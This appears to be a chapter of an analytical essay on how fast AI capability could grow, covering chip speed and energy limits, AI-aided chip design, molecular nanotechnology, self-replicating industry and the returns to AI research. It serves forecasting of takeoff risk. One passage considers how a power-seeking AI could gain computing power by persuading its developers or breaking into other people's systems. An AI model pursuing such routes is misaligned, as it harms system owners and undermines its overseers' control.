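20 + 80/N days

Suppose a project would take one copy of an AI 100 days, and 20 of those days are work that can't be divided among copies. Two copies would finish in 60 days and ten copies in 28, but no number of copies could finish in less than 20. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. A single copy that thought ten times as fast would finish in 10 days, because it would also speed up the work that can't be divided.

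A fast copy can also do the work of several slow ones by switching between tasks, but several slow copies usually can't match a fast one. An increase in speed is therefore generally worth more than the same increase in the number of copies, although neither helps while an AI waits for a laboratory experiment to finish.

Faster output also takes more energy per token. To write each token, a chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory. When it serves many users at once, they share each fetch, so the chip produces more in total but each user waits longer. In OpenAI's tests of the open model GPT-OSS-120B, Nvidia's GB200 system processed about 45,000 tokens a second per kilowatt of chip power at its most efficient setting, but only 427 at its top speed of 535 tokens a second per user. Each token therefore took about 105 times as much energy at top speed as at the most efficient setting.

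Better chips can improve this trade-off. OpenAI found that Jalapeño processed almost 23,000 tokens a second per kilowatt when running at the GB200's top speed, and that Jalapeño could reach 1,459 tokens a second per user. At that rate, an agent would need about 11 minutes to write a million tokens in sequence, compared with 31 minutes at the GB200's top speed.

OpenAI was testing its own product, and it used the chips' official power ratings instead of the power they actually drew. The research firm SemiAnalysis notes that the tests left out the most advanced open models, which are harder to get working on a new chip. Nvidia has also begun shipping a newer generation, Rubin.

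More hardware also allows larger models. If a model doesn't fit on one chip, several chips have to hold parts of it and exchange results, so their memory and connections can matter more than their arithmetic speed. Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* proposes an index that accounts for all three.

Training a larger model is easier with many chips at one site. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power in one data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 1 had the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in September 2024, and by June 2025 a site that Amazon built for Anthropic had the equivalent of 300,000.

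### How fast computing capacity is growing

In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI estimate that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI puts growth in 2023 at roughly sixfold, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 drove up demand for Nvidia's H100. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the signs of this are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

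If sales of AI computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, 60% of all the computing power ever sold would be less than a year old. A better design could therefore make up most of the world's supply soon after it reached full production.

This growth comes from both more chips and better ones. For example, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page reports that Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while the total computing power of the chips shipped doubled. The average chip was therefore about 21% more powerful, and most of the growth came from shipping more chips.

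Capacity to run AI agents has grown faster than raw computing power. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026), counts all chips sold to date and finds that capacity to run agents rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Capacity for 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision kind that many AI models use, rose only 2.6-fold. The same amount of arithmetic could therefore support about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier, largely because newer chips are better at moving data. Li expects growth to slow.

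Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the chips produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models, or billions using cheaper ones. They base this on how much high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI chip's processor, manufacturers will ship. Epoch AI found that the supply of this memory and of advanced packaging, which joins it to the processor, limited AI chip production in 2025 more than the supply of processors did. An AI that designed a better processor would not have removed either bottleneck.

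Money could become a limit too. Epoch AI says companies' spending on AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion a year, so building much faster would require dramatic changes in the economy.

### What AI has contributed to chip design

Google made the best-known early attempt to use AI for chip design. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a system to place large blocks of circuitry on a chip. They reported that it produced layouts at least as good as those of human experts in less than six hours. Google then used the method for its TPUs.

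Cheng, Kahng and colleagues tried to reproduce the method in 2023 and found that commercial software and simulated annealing, a search technique from the 1980s, generally did better. Google's researchers replied that the team had not trained the method on earlier chips and had used far less computing power than the original work. The dispute was mostly about whether the AI beat existing software, which is a harder test than beating people.

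By 2025, AI systems were also changing the circuits themselves. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for an upcoming TPU. Early that year, OpenAI began using GPT-4o on the design of the Jalapeño chip, and it described the results in *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (November 2026). One redesigned multiplier took up about 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two, according to a summary of that report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (iFeng), *AI开始优化芯片“大脑”* (2026). OpenAI estimates that all the changes together shrank the chip's vector unit by about 13% and its matrix unit by about 10%, and these units do most of the calculations in a language model.

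OpenAI's models also rewrote the code that describes some of the circuits in AMD's next flagship graphics processor. This improved a combined measure of power, performance and area (PPA) by up to 14% over designs that engineers had already heavily optimized. AMD has put some of the changes into chips it recently sent for manufacture. OpenAI says this much progress would normally take about a year but took less than five months. The gains were below 10% for important parts of AMD's next flagship central processor.

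The 14% in the headline of Ferreira (2026), *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, was the best result among certain blocks of the chip, though the headline could suggest that the whole processor improved by that much. If one block filled 30% of a chip and shrank by 14%, the chip would shrink by only about 4%. A combined score also doesn't show whether the gain came from lower power use, higher speed or smaller size.

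Even if every AI chip became 14% more powerful, the gain would equal only about seven weeks of recent growth in the computing power sold each quarter. It would still be worth a lot of money, and such gains could add up if AI systems kept finding them.

Hardware improvements may become harder to find. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, describes a project in which language models designed new processor logic. On one set of tests for which engineers had already done heavy optimization, the models needed 18 days to gain another 0.9%. The Berkeley researcher Karandikar told the site that people still provided much of the guidance and the new ideas, while the model worked out many of the details.

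AI could also make chip design cheaper. SemiAnalysis describes a "massive bottleneck" in chip design, caused by growing complexity, shorter schedules and a shortage of engineers. One of AMD's latest AI chips has 320 billion transistors, and a third of the US semiconductor workforce is over 55. If AI lowered design costs, a company might be able to afford a specialized chip for each kind of model, which could be a much bigger improvement than a slightly smaller multiplier circuit.

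### From design to data center

Getting from a finished chip design to a working data center takes a long time. In 2021, the Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group, said that making an advanced chip could take 14 to 20 weeks and as many as 1,400 steps, followed by about six weeks of packaging and testing. The other times below are rough ranges, and some stages overlap.

| Stage | Typical time | What better thinking could do | What would still take time |
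|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 12–24 months | Write, test and improve circuits faster | Large simulations |
| Fabrication | 3–5 months | Schedule machines better and waste fewer wafers | Hundreds of physical steps, many in a fixed order |
| Packaging and testing | About 6 weeks | Find faults sooner | Memory supply and packaging machines |
| Preparing for mass production | 6–12 months | Write software early and diagnose problems | Reliability tests and repairs to the design |
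| Data center and power supply | 1–5 years | Choose sites and plan construction | Building work, transformers and power plants |

OpenAI (2026) says that Jalapeño went from initial design to tape-out, when a company sends a design for manufacture, in nine months. Roach (2026) says in *‘This is how AI should be used’* that this was half the typical time.

AI's share of the credit is uncertain. Tom's Hardware, reporting on the chip's launch, said it was unclear how extensively the companies had used AI. OpenAI also credits close cooperation between its hardware and software engineers, and the expertise of its partner Broadcom. AMD said in 2024 that the industry was cutting design cycles for AI chips from 18–24 months to 12, so nine months may be a smaller improvement than it sounds.

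The nine months also leave out earlier work. The server-hardware site ServeTheHome reports that the nine-month count began with the first code describing the circuits. Jon Peddie Research, which follows the chip industry, dates the start of the project to mid-2024 and tape-out to November 2025, about 16 months later. OpenAI had samples running in its laboratory by June 2026 and planned to start using the chip in data centers by the end of the year.

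The project took about 30 months from start to first use. If an AI had done the nine months of detailed design instantly, the project would still have taken about 21 months, or about 14 if the AI had done all the design work instantly.

Better thinking could shorten some of the remaining time. A serious mistake can send a chip back to the factory for several months, so an AI could save more time by getting the design right the first time than by working faster. It could also start designing the next chip while the factory made the current one. New designs would then appear more often, even though each would still take as long to reach a data center.

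Making more chips than existing factories can produce takes even longer. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, started building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and began mass production there in late 2024.

The chips also need buildings and electricity. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that US power projects completed in 2023 had typically taken nearly five years to go from requesting a grid connection to operating.

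Determined developers can sometimes avoid such delays. Colossus 1 opened after only 122 days of construction because its owner used an empty factory and brought in gas turbines. Manufacturing with molecular machines, if it is possible, might shorten other steps.

An AI that wanted more computing power within weeks would do better to acquire existing chips. It could rent them, persuade its developers to provide them, or break into other people's systems. None of these would add to the world's supply, so the AI would compete with everyone else who wanted chips. Competition may be strong, since Epoch AI warns that demand for AI may soon exceed the capacity to supply it.

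### The energy limit

According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI's data centers are currently limited by electricity, not by money or floor space. With a fixed power supply, chips that do twice as much work per joule can run twice as many copies of an AI.

Physics limits how far this can go. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least energy needed to erase one bit of information. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an entropy of k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Resetting it to 0 removes that entropy. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, which means that they must absorb heat of at least

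E = kT ln 2

where T is their temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, this is roughly 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Running the chip colder lowers the bound for the chip itself, but a refrigerator needs at least as much energy to carry the heat away as the cold chip saves.

Current chips use far more energy than the theoretical minimum. Nvidia rates each GB200 processor at 1,200 watts, and it can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second on 16-bit numbers. That comes to about 5 × 10⁻¹³ joules per calculation, or about 170 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. But each calculation erases many bits. If it erased 1,000, the chip would be using about 170,000 times the minimum.

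Ordinary chips cannot close most of that gap. Their transistors must use enough energy to keep thermal noise from flipping bits, and sending signals along wires takes more. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) accounts for both and estimates that the current kind of transistor could become roughly 200 times as efficient as it was in 2023. If efficiency doubled every two years, chips would reach that limit about 15 years later.

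Landauer's bound applies only to erasing information, so a reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run each step backwards, could in principle use less energy. Nobody has built one that could compete with today's AI chips. The bound also doesn't limit how much energy an AI could use in total, which would depend on how many chips and power plants it could build.

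## What could nanotechnology and other physical engineering add?

How many chips and power plants an AI could build depends partly on its manufacturing methods. Bostrom expects a singleton to want better manufacturing, possibly through molecular nanotechnology, which would build products by placing molecules or atoms precisely. He allows that another method might turn out to be better, so his argument does not depend on nanotechnology working. He also has in mind von Neumann probes, which are spacecraft that would copy and repair themselves.

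A method that could make almost anything from cheap materials would help an agent whether it wanted paperclips, hospitals or telescopes. A self-replicating probe would also help, because the agent would only have to build the first one. Its copies could gradually settle much of the observable universe, if nobody else lives there. Bostrom thinks this would be worthwhile even for an agent that cared only about its home planet. The agent could turn material from elsewhere into computers that work out better ways to use the planet's resources, or into defenses around the planet.

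Nanotechnology could help an AI become more intelligent quite soon. It might produce computers more efficient than any built from today's transistors, power supplies to run them, and laboratory instruments for developing the next generation of both. Interstellar probes would not contribute to a takeoff that lasted months or a few years, because a probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would need more than 40 years to reach the nearest star.

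### Drexler's proposal

In 1981, the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed that machines could build complex objects by holding reactive molecules in exactly the right places. He called such a machine an assembler in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986). He expected assemblers to "bond atoms together in virtually any stable pattern", as quoted in Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing*. He set out the physics in *Nanosystems* (1992).

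Chemists usually mix molecules in a liquid and let random motion bring them together. They control the result mainly by choosing molecules that react in some places and not in others. In Drexler's scheme, a conveyor would carry a molecule to a mechanical arm, and the arm would press it against one spot on the product, where it would bond. The rest of the product would stay unchanged because nothing reactive had touched it. Drexler called this mechanosynthesis. The same arms could make a different product by following different instructions.

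Small machines would also work fast. If a moving part is a million times smaller but travels at the same speed, it can repeat its movement a million times as often. Drexler concluded that a factory's output per kilogram of machinery would rise by the same factor. In letters to the chemist Richard Smalley, printed in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003), he said he expected each arm to perform about a million steps a second.

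One arm would still be too slow to be of much use. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so an arm that added a million atoms a second would take 1.6 billion years to make a gram. Making a gram in an hour would take about 14 trillion arms. The only plausible way to get so many is for the machines to build more machines.

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* warned that self-copying assemblers could threaten life on Earth. By 2003, he was describing a desktop factory in which small mechanical arms made small parts and larger arms joined them. It could build more factories like itself but would contain no free-roaming robots.

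### The debate with Smalley

Smalley won a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, a family of carbon molecules. In his 2001 Scientific American article *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, he wrote that we would "never" see Drexler's robots.

Smalley gave two reasons, which appear in excerpts that Hal Finney posted in 2001. The first was the "fat fingers" problem. How an atom bonds depends on all the atoms around it, so Smalley thought an assembler would need a separate finger to control each atom near the reaction. Because the fingers would themselves be made of atoms, they would not all fit in the reaction space, which is about a nanometer (a billionth of a meter) across. The second was the "sticky fingers" problem, in which an atom would bond to the finger carrying it and often would not come off in the right place.

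Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. An assembler would carry a whole molecule, whose atoms are already bonded together. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the designer could change the molecule, its position or the target. This answers the first problem well, since ordinary chemistry also works without anything holding each atom, but it answers the second less well because the arm still has to release the molecule.

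Smalley then argued that pushing two molecules together would usually cause some reaction, but rarely the desired one. The atoms have to move along a particular path, and enzymes guide them by surrounding them with a carefully shaped group of other atoms. He concluded that an assembler would need something like an enzyme at the end of its arm.

Drexler had compared assemblers to enzymes and to ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins. Smalley objected that enzymes work only in water, so an assembler that used them could make little beyond "the meat and bone of biology" and could not make steel, copper or a silicon crystal. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and arms would bring the molecules together, and chemical groups fixed near the reaction could serve some of the functions of a solvent or catalyst. He also noted that chemists already make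 diamond and semiconductors from vapor.

Smalley overstated his point about water. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), part of an official review of US nanotechnology research, cites the protein complex that makes oxygen in photosynthesis. This complex works in a strong electric field at a boundary, not in an ordinary watery environment. But Smalley also suspected that only "a very, very short list" of dry reactions would work reliably. Drexler could offer calculations and comparisons with known chemistry, but no working example of his own.

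The two problems with fingers have little to do with self-copying. Freitas and Merkle point out in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that both are objections to mechanosynthesis. A factory full of ordinary machine tools could copy itself without placing individual atoms precisely.

The National Research Council found that Drexler's case used accepted science, but that nobody could reliably predict which reactions the systems he proposed could carry out, how fast they would run, or how often errors would occur. Calculations can show that a structure would be stable, but not how to build it. The council recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations.

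### Placing atoms with a microscope

Some of those demonstrations came in 2026 from the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies. The company grew out of Nanofactory Corporation, according to the biography of one of its scientists in *Frontiers of Longevity Science*. Freitas and Merkle are among the researchers on its papers.

The company uses a scanning tunneling microscope, which normally maps a surface by measuring a tiny electric current between the surface and a sharp tip. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, reversed the arrangement. Tall molecules standing on a flat surface served as the tips, and the workpiece, a silicon chip with a layer of hydrogen, moved above them.

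To place a pair of carbon atoms, the researchers first removed two hydrogen atoms from the chip, which exposed two reactive silicon atoms. They then removed the iodine atom that protected the carbon pair at the top of one of the tall molecules. They repeatedly moved the chip towards the molecule and back with the voltage off, going 50 trillionths of a meter closer each time and taking an image after each attempt. Eventually the carbon pair bonded to the silicon. As the chip pulled away, the pair broke off the molecule and stayed on the chip.

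Cowie and colleagues placed pairs of carbon atoms on a chip, succeeding in 184 of 197 attempts (93%). They drew an X from nine pairs. They also attached a second pair to one already on the chip, making a chain of four atoms. Building two such chains side by side took four steps, which succeeded 93%, 97%, 92% and 84% of the time. If the steps are independent, the whole sequence should work about 70% of the time.

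So mechanosynthesis can work in a vacuum, without water or enzymes, and the tool can release the atoms it places, which refutes Smalley's broadest claims. His claim that only a short list of reactions would work this way is holding up better. The company has added pairs of carbon atoms and removed hydrogen, carbon and silicon atoms. Making the carbon patterns required a temperature of 4 kelvins (−269°C) and a new molecule for each pair of atoms.

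Manufacturing would need far greater reliability. If each step worked 93% of the time, a sequence of 100 steps would succeed less than once in a thousand tries. A product that took a million steps would have an even chance of being flawless only if each step failed no more than about 7 times in 10 million. Repairs would make a higher failure rate acceptable. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) made a start on repair by picking up stray silicon atoms that earlier steps had left on the surface.

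### Proteins, DNA and robot laboratories

Living cells already build precise molecular machines in enormous numbers. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, from If Anyone Builds It, treats the ribosome as proof that extraordinary machines are possible, and biology as a lower limit on what they could do. It adds that ribosomes can make more than protein, since some of the proteins they produce build bone. This is strong evidence that self-copying molecular machinery can exist, but much weaker evidence that such machinery could make computer chips or run without a cell's supply of food and water.

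Researchers can now design proteins that do not exist in nature and have microbes produce them. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing such proteins. Designed proteins can bind to a chosen target, speed up certain reactions or assemble themselves into cages. But each one does a particular job, and nobody has designed a protein machine that can build whatever its instructions describe.

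DNA is easier to shape. In DNA origami, which Paul Rothemund introduced in 2006, short strands fold a long one into a chosen form, typically about 100 nanometers across. A test tube can hold billions of copies, and chemists can attach other molecules at chosen points. But each new shape requires a new set of strands, and the parts still find their places by random motion. The National Research Council explains that simple self-assembly cannot correct errors, so the share of good products falls as the number of parts rises.

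AI-run laboratories can search for new materials and methods. In 2023, researchers in Berkeley reported that their A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days, using robots to mix powders, heat them and examine the results with X-rays. Other chemists disputed whether the materials were new. Such a laboratory can choose its next experiment without human input, but only from those its equipment can perform, and it cannot build another laboratory.

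### Thirty doublings

A self-copying system that starts at 1 kilogram needs about 30 doublings to reach a million tonnes (a billion kilograms), because 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion. That takes 30 days at one doubling a day, or 30 years at one a year.

Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the funder Coefficient Giving, has estimated how fast self-building industry could grow. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, considers a whole economy, and *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power* (2026), from his series on the same subject, considers its energy supply. Living things are much faster:

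| System | Doubling time | Time for 30 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* bacteria with plenty of food | 20 minutes | 10 hours |
| The fastest algae | About 2 hours | 2.5 days |
| Solar power built by robots | 10 days to a month | 10 months to 2.5 years |
| Fully automated economy | About a year | 30 years |

The last row is misleading in one way, because an automated economy would start from existing factories rather than from 1 kilogram. Ten doublings would raise those factories' output about a thousandfold.

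The first rows are misleading in the other direction, because half of the growth comes in the last doubling, which has to produce 500,000 tonnes. If each kilogram took 20 megajoules to make, a system that doubled daily would need about 116 gigawatts on its final day, roughly a quarter of the average output of all US power plants. Bacteria grow quickly by eating food that contains energy other organisms have already captured, and they stop growing when the food runs out.

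The same difficulty applies to a suggestion from a commenter on *The industrial explosion*. Fruit flies can double their mass every one to three days, so the commenter proposes growing huge numbers of fly-like creatures and merging them into larger biological robots. Something would still have to grow the food, and nobody knows how to make the robots.

### Factories that build factories

Binder's estimate for the whole economy starts from US government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. He assumes that AI can do all the mental work people do and can control robots well enough to do the physical work, but that production methods otherwise stay the same. If the economy used everything it made to build more factories, machines, robots and chips, its physical output would double about once a year. Construction time would lengthen this, but the doubling time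 would still be well under two years. If people consumed half the output, doubling would take 20 months.

Today's economy grows far more slowly because there would be nobody to staff extra factories. Robots would remove that limit cheaply. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks.

Production would grow slowly at first because the world has few robots and too few of the machine tools that make them. Binder expects total production to take several years to double the first time. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two.

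Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that about 16,000 humanoid robots were produced in 2025 and that output has doubled every six months since 2022. The current supply of high-precision reducers, the gearboxes for robot joints, would limit production to about 500,000 a year. At the recent pace, manufacturers would reach that limit in two and a half years. Because these robots do not yet build one another, the six-month doubling time describes a young industry that can draw on a much larger one. Self-building factories might take longer to double.

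Better technology could speed up the whole process, and Binder works out the limit for energy, which depends on how long a solar panel must run to repay the energy used to make it. His design is a thin plastic film that robots unroll on the ground and replace after a year. Making a square meter takes about 4.1 megajoules, and it delivers 40 watts on average, so it repays that energy in about 28 hours. Batteries, converters and 1,000 kilometers of power lines raise the time to about 10 days. With factories and supply-chain delays included, the shortest doubling time is between 10 days and a month.

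Nanotechnology would still face this limit if it had to store power overnight and send it across a country, because its batteries and wires would obey the same physics. Binder cannot rule out that energy supplies would double every several days if nanotechnology did everything locally. Robots and chips have longer supply chains than solar film, so they might hold back the rest of the economy.

Binder's figures are maximum rates. The person who reposted Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analysis shows such growth is possible but provides very little evidence of how likely it is. Governments might forbid it, for example. Binder replies that an automated economy could be built almost anywhere and would be so profitable that some country would allow it. He also considers what would happen if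 robots could not do one task in 20. People freed from the other 19 could move to that one, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. That seems right if the people can learn the task and live where the work is. The assumption that AI could do nearly all physical work matters much more, and input-output tables can't test it.

### How many experiments could a superintelligence skip?

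In a 2008 book chapter, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a superintelligence that designed proteins, ordered them from commercial laboratories and had someone combine them into a primitive machine that could build better ones. He thought this might take about a week. The AI in his story got its design right with almost no trial and error.

Calculation can replace some experiments. Physicists know the laws that govern chemistry, so an AI could reject many designs that would fall apart or react with the wrong thing. But exact calculations quickly become impossible on ordinary computers. In general, describing the quantum state of 50 particles that each have two possible states takes about 10¹⁵ numbers, and every extra particle doubles the total. Chemists therefore use approximations, and they usually consider an energy error of 0.04 electronvolts very good.

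In experiments at CBN Nano Technologies, Blue and colleagues tried placing carbon pairs on bare silicon, without a layer of hydrogen. They calculated that the pair's bond to the tool had a strength of 5.213 electronvolts and its bond to the silicon 5.184, a difference too small to predict which would break. The tool left the carbon on the silicon in 107 of 197 attempts.

The researchers then designed a tool to pull silicon atoms out of the surface. They shortened its legs and replaced a germanium atom with carbon, which they calculated would strengthen the tool's grip on the carbon pair to 5.488 electronvolts. It removed silicon in all 163 attempts. They had used theory to design a better tool, but they had to test it to find out how much better it was. A superintelligence with better approximations might need fewer trials, but it would still have to check how each tool stood on its surface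 and whether anything had contaminated the chip.

Even 163 successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate of nearly 2%, which would ruin a product that took thousands of steps. To show directly that a step fails less than once in a million tries, an experimenter needs about 3 million tries without a failure. At ten minutes each, those tries would take one microscope 57 years. An arm running at Drexler's million steps a second, which nobody has built yet, could finish them in three seconds.

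In biology, much of the information a simulation would need is missing. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* notes that even *E. coli*, the most widely studied microbe, has hundreds of genes whose functions are unknown, and that biologists cannot predict what a given combination of mutations will do. An AI might learn a lot from existing data, but to learn the rest it would have to run experiments and wait for cells to grow.

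Suppose a project needs 50 rounds of experiments, each with a week of design and two weeks in the laboratory, for a total of 150 weeks. An AI that did the design work instantly would cut this to 100 weeks. If its predictions were also good enough to skip four rounds in five, the project would take 20 weeks. A superintelligence could therefore save a great deal of time while still running some experiments, and accurate prediction would help it more than fast thinking.

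### The first machine

The first working assembler is hard to build because the best tool for making one would be another assembler. The National Research Council noted that people can model the necessary tools on a computer but cannot yet make them. Drexler planned to work up in stages. Self-assembly would first produce simple molecular machines that work in liquid. These machines would give chemists some control over where reactions happen, which the chemists could use to build more capable machines. Each stage would need its own experiments, and a failure at one could force a change to the next.

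A self-copying machine also has to pass a threshold. If it makes, on average, fewer than one working copy before it breaks, the population dies out. Suppose a copy takes a billion steps and any error ruins it. With one error per billion steps, 37% of copies would work, so a machine that lasted long enough to make three copies would just pass the threshold. With one error per hundred million steps, fewer than one copy in 20,000 would work, and almost no machine would leave a successor.

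Beyond that threshold, growth could be very quick. A machine made of a billion carbon atoms would weigh about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, so it and its copies would need 56 doublings to reach a total of 1 kilogram and another 30 to reach a million tonnes. At one doubling a day, with enough energy and materials, that would take less than three months. If the first machine had taken 20 years to develop, mostly in the laboratory, doubling twice as fast would save about six weeks, while halving the number of experiments could save nearly ten years.

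## When does improvement speed up further improvement?

Self-copying machines that double in number every day will keep up that pace until they run short of energy or materials, because a copy works no faster than the original. An AI that improves its own software might double its abilities in less and less time, if each improvement made the next one quicker.

For progress to accelerate, each doubling of the inputs must take less time than the one before, even though it adds twice as much, according to *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* by the research group Forethought. A feedback loop alone does not guarantee this. The world economy has one, since it uses some of its output to build more machines, but that does not make it grow faster every year.

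### The simplest model

Suppose AI does all the research into its own software, on a fixed number of chips. Whenever software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, which speeds up progress. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each doubling takes more research than the last.

The returns to research, r, measure how quickly the work gets harder. If all the research done so far doubles, software efficiency doubles r times. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. Since there are now twice as many AI researchers to do it, each doubling takes

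2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. If r is exactly 1, the extra researchers just make up for the extra difficulty. Here is what happens if the first doubling takes 12 months:

| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 14.3 months | 17.0 months | 25 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 9.5 months | 6.3 years |
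| 2 | 8.5 months | 6.0 months | 3.3 years |

With r at 0.8, the AI completes its second doubling after about 26 months, and with r at 1.2, after about 23, so an observer would struggle to tell the two cases apart during the first two years.

### Why the infinite endpoint is not a forecast

With r at 1.2, the intervals shrink so fast that an infinite number of doublings would fit into about nine years and two months. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) doubts that anyone working on these models expects this to happen. He explains that they expect reality to depart from the model before the endpoint, perhaps because capability has an upper limit. If progress followed the model for ten doublings and then stopped, the AI would still become 1,000 times as efficient in about six years.

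Ord also points to the time each trip around the loop takes, which he calls the generation time. In the model with r at 1.2, the 35th doubling takes about a week. A company that needs three months to train and test each new system could not go around the loop that often. Ord shows that growth cannot reach infinity by a fixed date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero.

Progress could still be very fast if every generation took the same amount of time. Suppose each generation takes three months, and the first multiplies the AI's efficiency by two, the second by four, the third by eight and so on. The AI would be 1,024 times as efficient after one year and about 69 billion times as efficient after two. This growth is faster than exponential, but efficiency would remain finite at every date.

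The usual economic equations make the rate of progress proportional to some power of A, the AI's current level. In these equations, any growth faster than exponential becomes infinite in a finite time. Ord points out that if the rate were proportional to A log A instead, growth would stay faster than exponential forever without becoming infinite. He expects any real period of accelerating growth to end when developers can no longer shorten the generation time.

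### Do ideas get harder to find too quickly?

David Chalmers argued more generally in 2010 that an explosion would follow if gains in intelligence always brought proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligence. An AI 10% more intelligent than its designers would then be 10% better at designing AI, so it could build a successor that was another 10% more intelligent. After 50 generations, intelligence would have increased about 117-fold. If every generation took equally long, this would be ordinary exponential growth, as in the borderline case where r is 1. The 50 generations would take about four years if each took a month, or 50 years if each took a year.

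Thorstad objects that ideas get harder to find, so the same gain in ability may produce less and less progress. AI research has already used up some easy gains that can't be repeated, such as removing duplicate text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from (Tadepalli 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*). Ideas have also become harder to find in the chip industry, where the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

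But r already accounts for this difficulty. While the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or about four doublings, chip density doubled about 20 times, so r for chips is about 5, far above the threshold. If chips had been doing all the research, and had needed nothing else to do it, progress would have accelerated even though ideas were getting much harder to find. So Thorstad's objection succeeds only if ideas get harder to find faster than the number of AI researchers grows.

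### Estimates of r

Researchers usually estimate r by comparing the growth rate of software efficiency with that of research effort. If both triple every year, r is 1.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, measured research effort in two ways, first by counting published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language processing. With this count, their central estimates of r were above 1 in all three fields and highest for language models, but the uncertainty was very large.

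Ho and Whitfill then turned to OpenAI, where spending on compute had grown about 3.7-fold a year since late 2022 and staff about 2.3-fold. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight because they guessed that it took about two-thirds of research money. By this measure, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. They assumed software efficiency was growing threefold a year, which puts r at about 0.95, just below the threshold.

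Both methods leave out some relevant research. Language models use residual connections, a technique that owes a great deal to computer vision research, and OpenAI also draws on academic research. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's own, so including it would lower the estimated growth of research effort and raise the estimate of r.

The growth of software efficiency matters even more, and estimates of it vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues list several, which would give very different results in Ho and Whitfill's calculation for OpenAI:

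| Growth in software efficiency | What the estimate covers | r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold a year | Initial training of small models | 0.35 |
| 2.5-fold a year | Initial training of the largest models | 0.8 |
| 3-fold a year | Initial training | 0.95 |
| 10-fold a year | All software improvements | 2.0 |

Tadepalli's newer estimate is 1.07, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52. Each doubling would take more than twice as long as the last at the bottom of that range, and about a third less time at the top.

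### More researchers or better ones

The r model measures progress by how many AI researchers the chips can run, not by how capable each one is. Ho and Whitfill say that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably have had little effect on the world. Tadepalli similarly points out that the standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

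Tadepalli separates efficiency, which is how much research AI can do with a given amount of compute, from capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all. Acceleration can sustain itself only if both improve fast enough. Suppose AI can do half the tasks and people have to do the rest. Under Tadepalli's main assumptions, research could go at most about six times as fast as with people alone, even with unlimited AI labor. If AI learned to do more tasks without becoming more efficient, the same chips would have to cover more work, and progress would again run into a limit.

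Tadepalli estimates how fast capability is growing using METR's measure of the longest tasks that AI can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. That length has doubled every four to seven months. Tadepalli estimates the returns for capability at 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, although the 95% range runs from 0.60 to 8.22.

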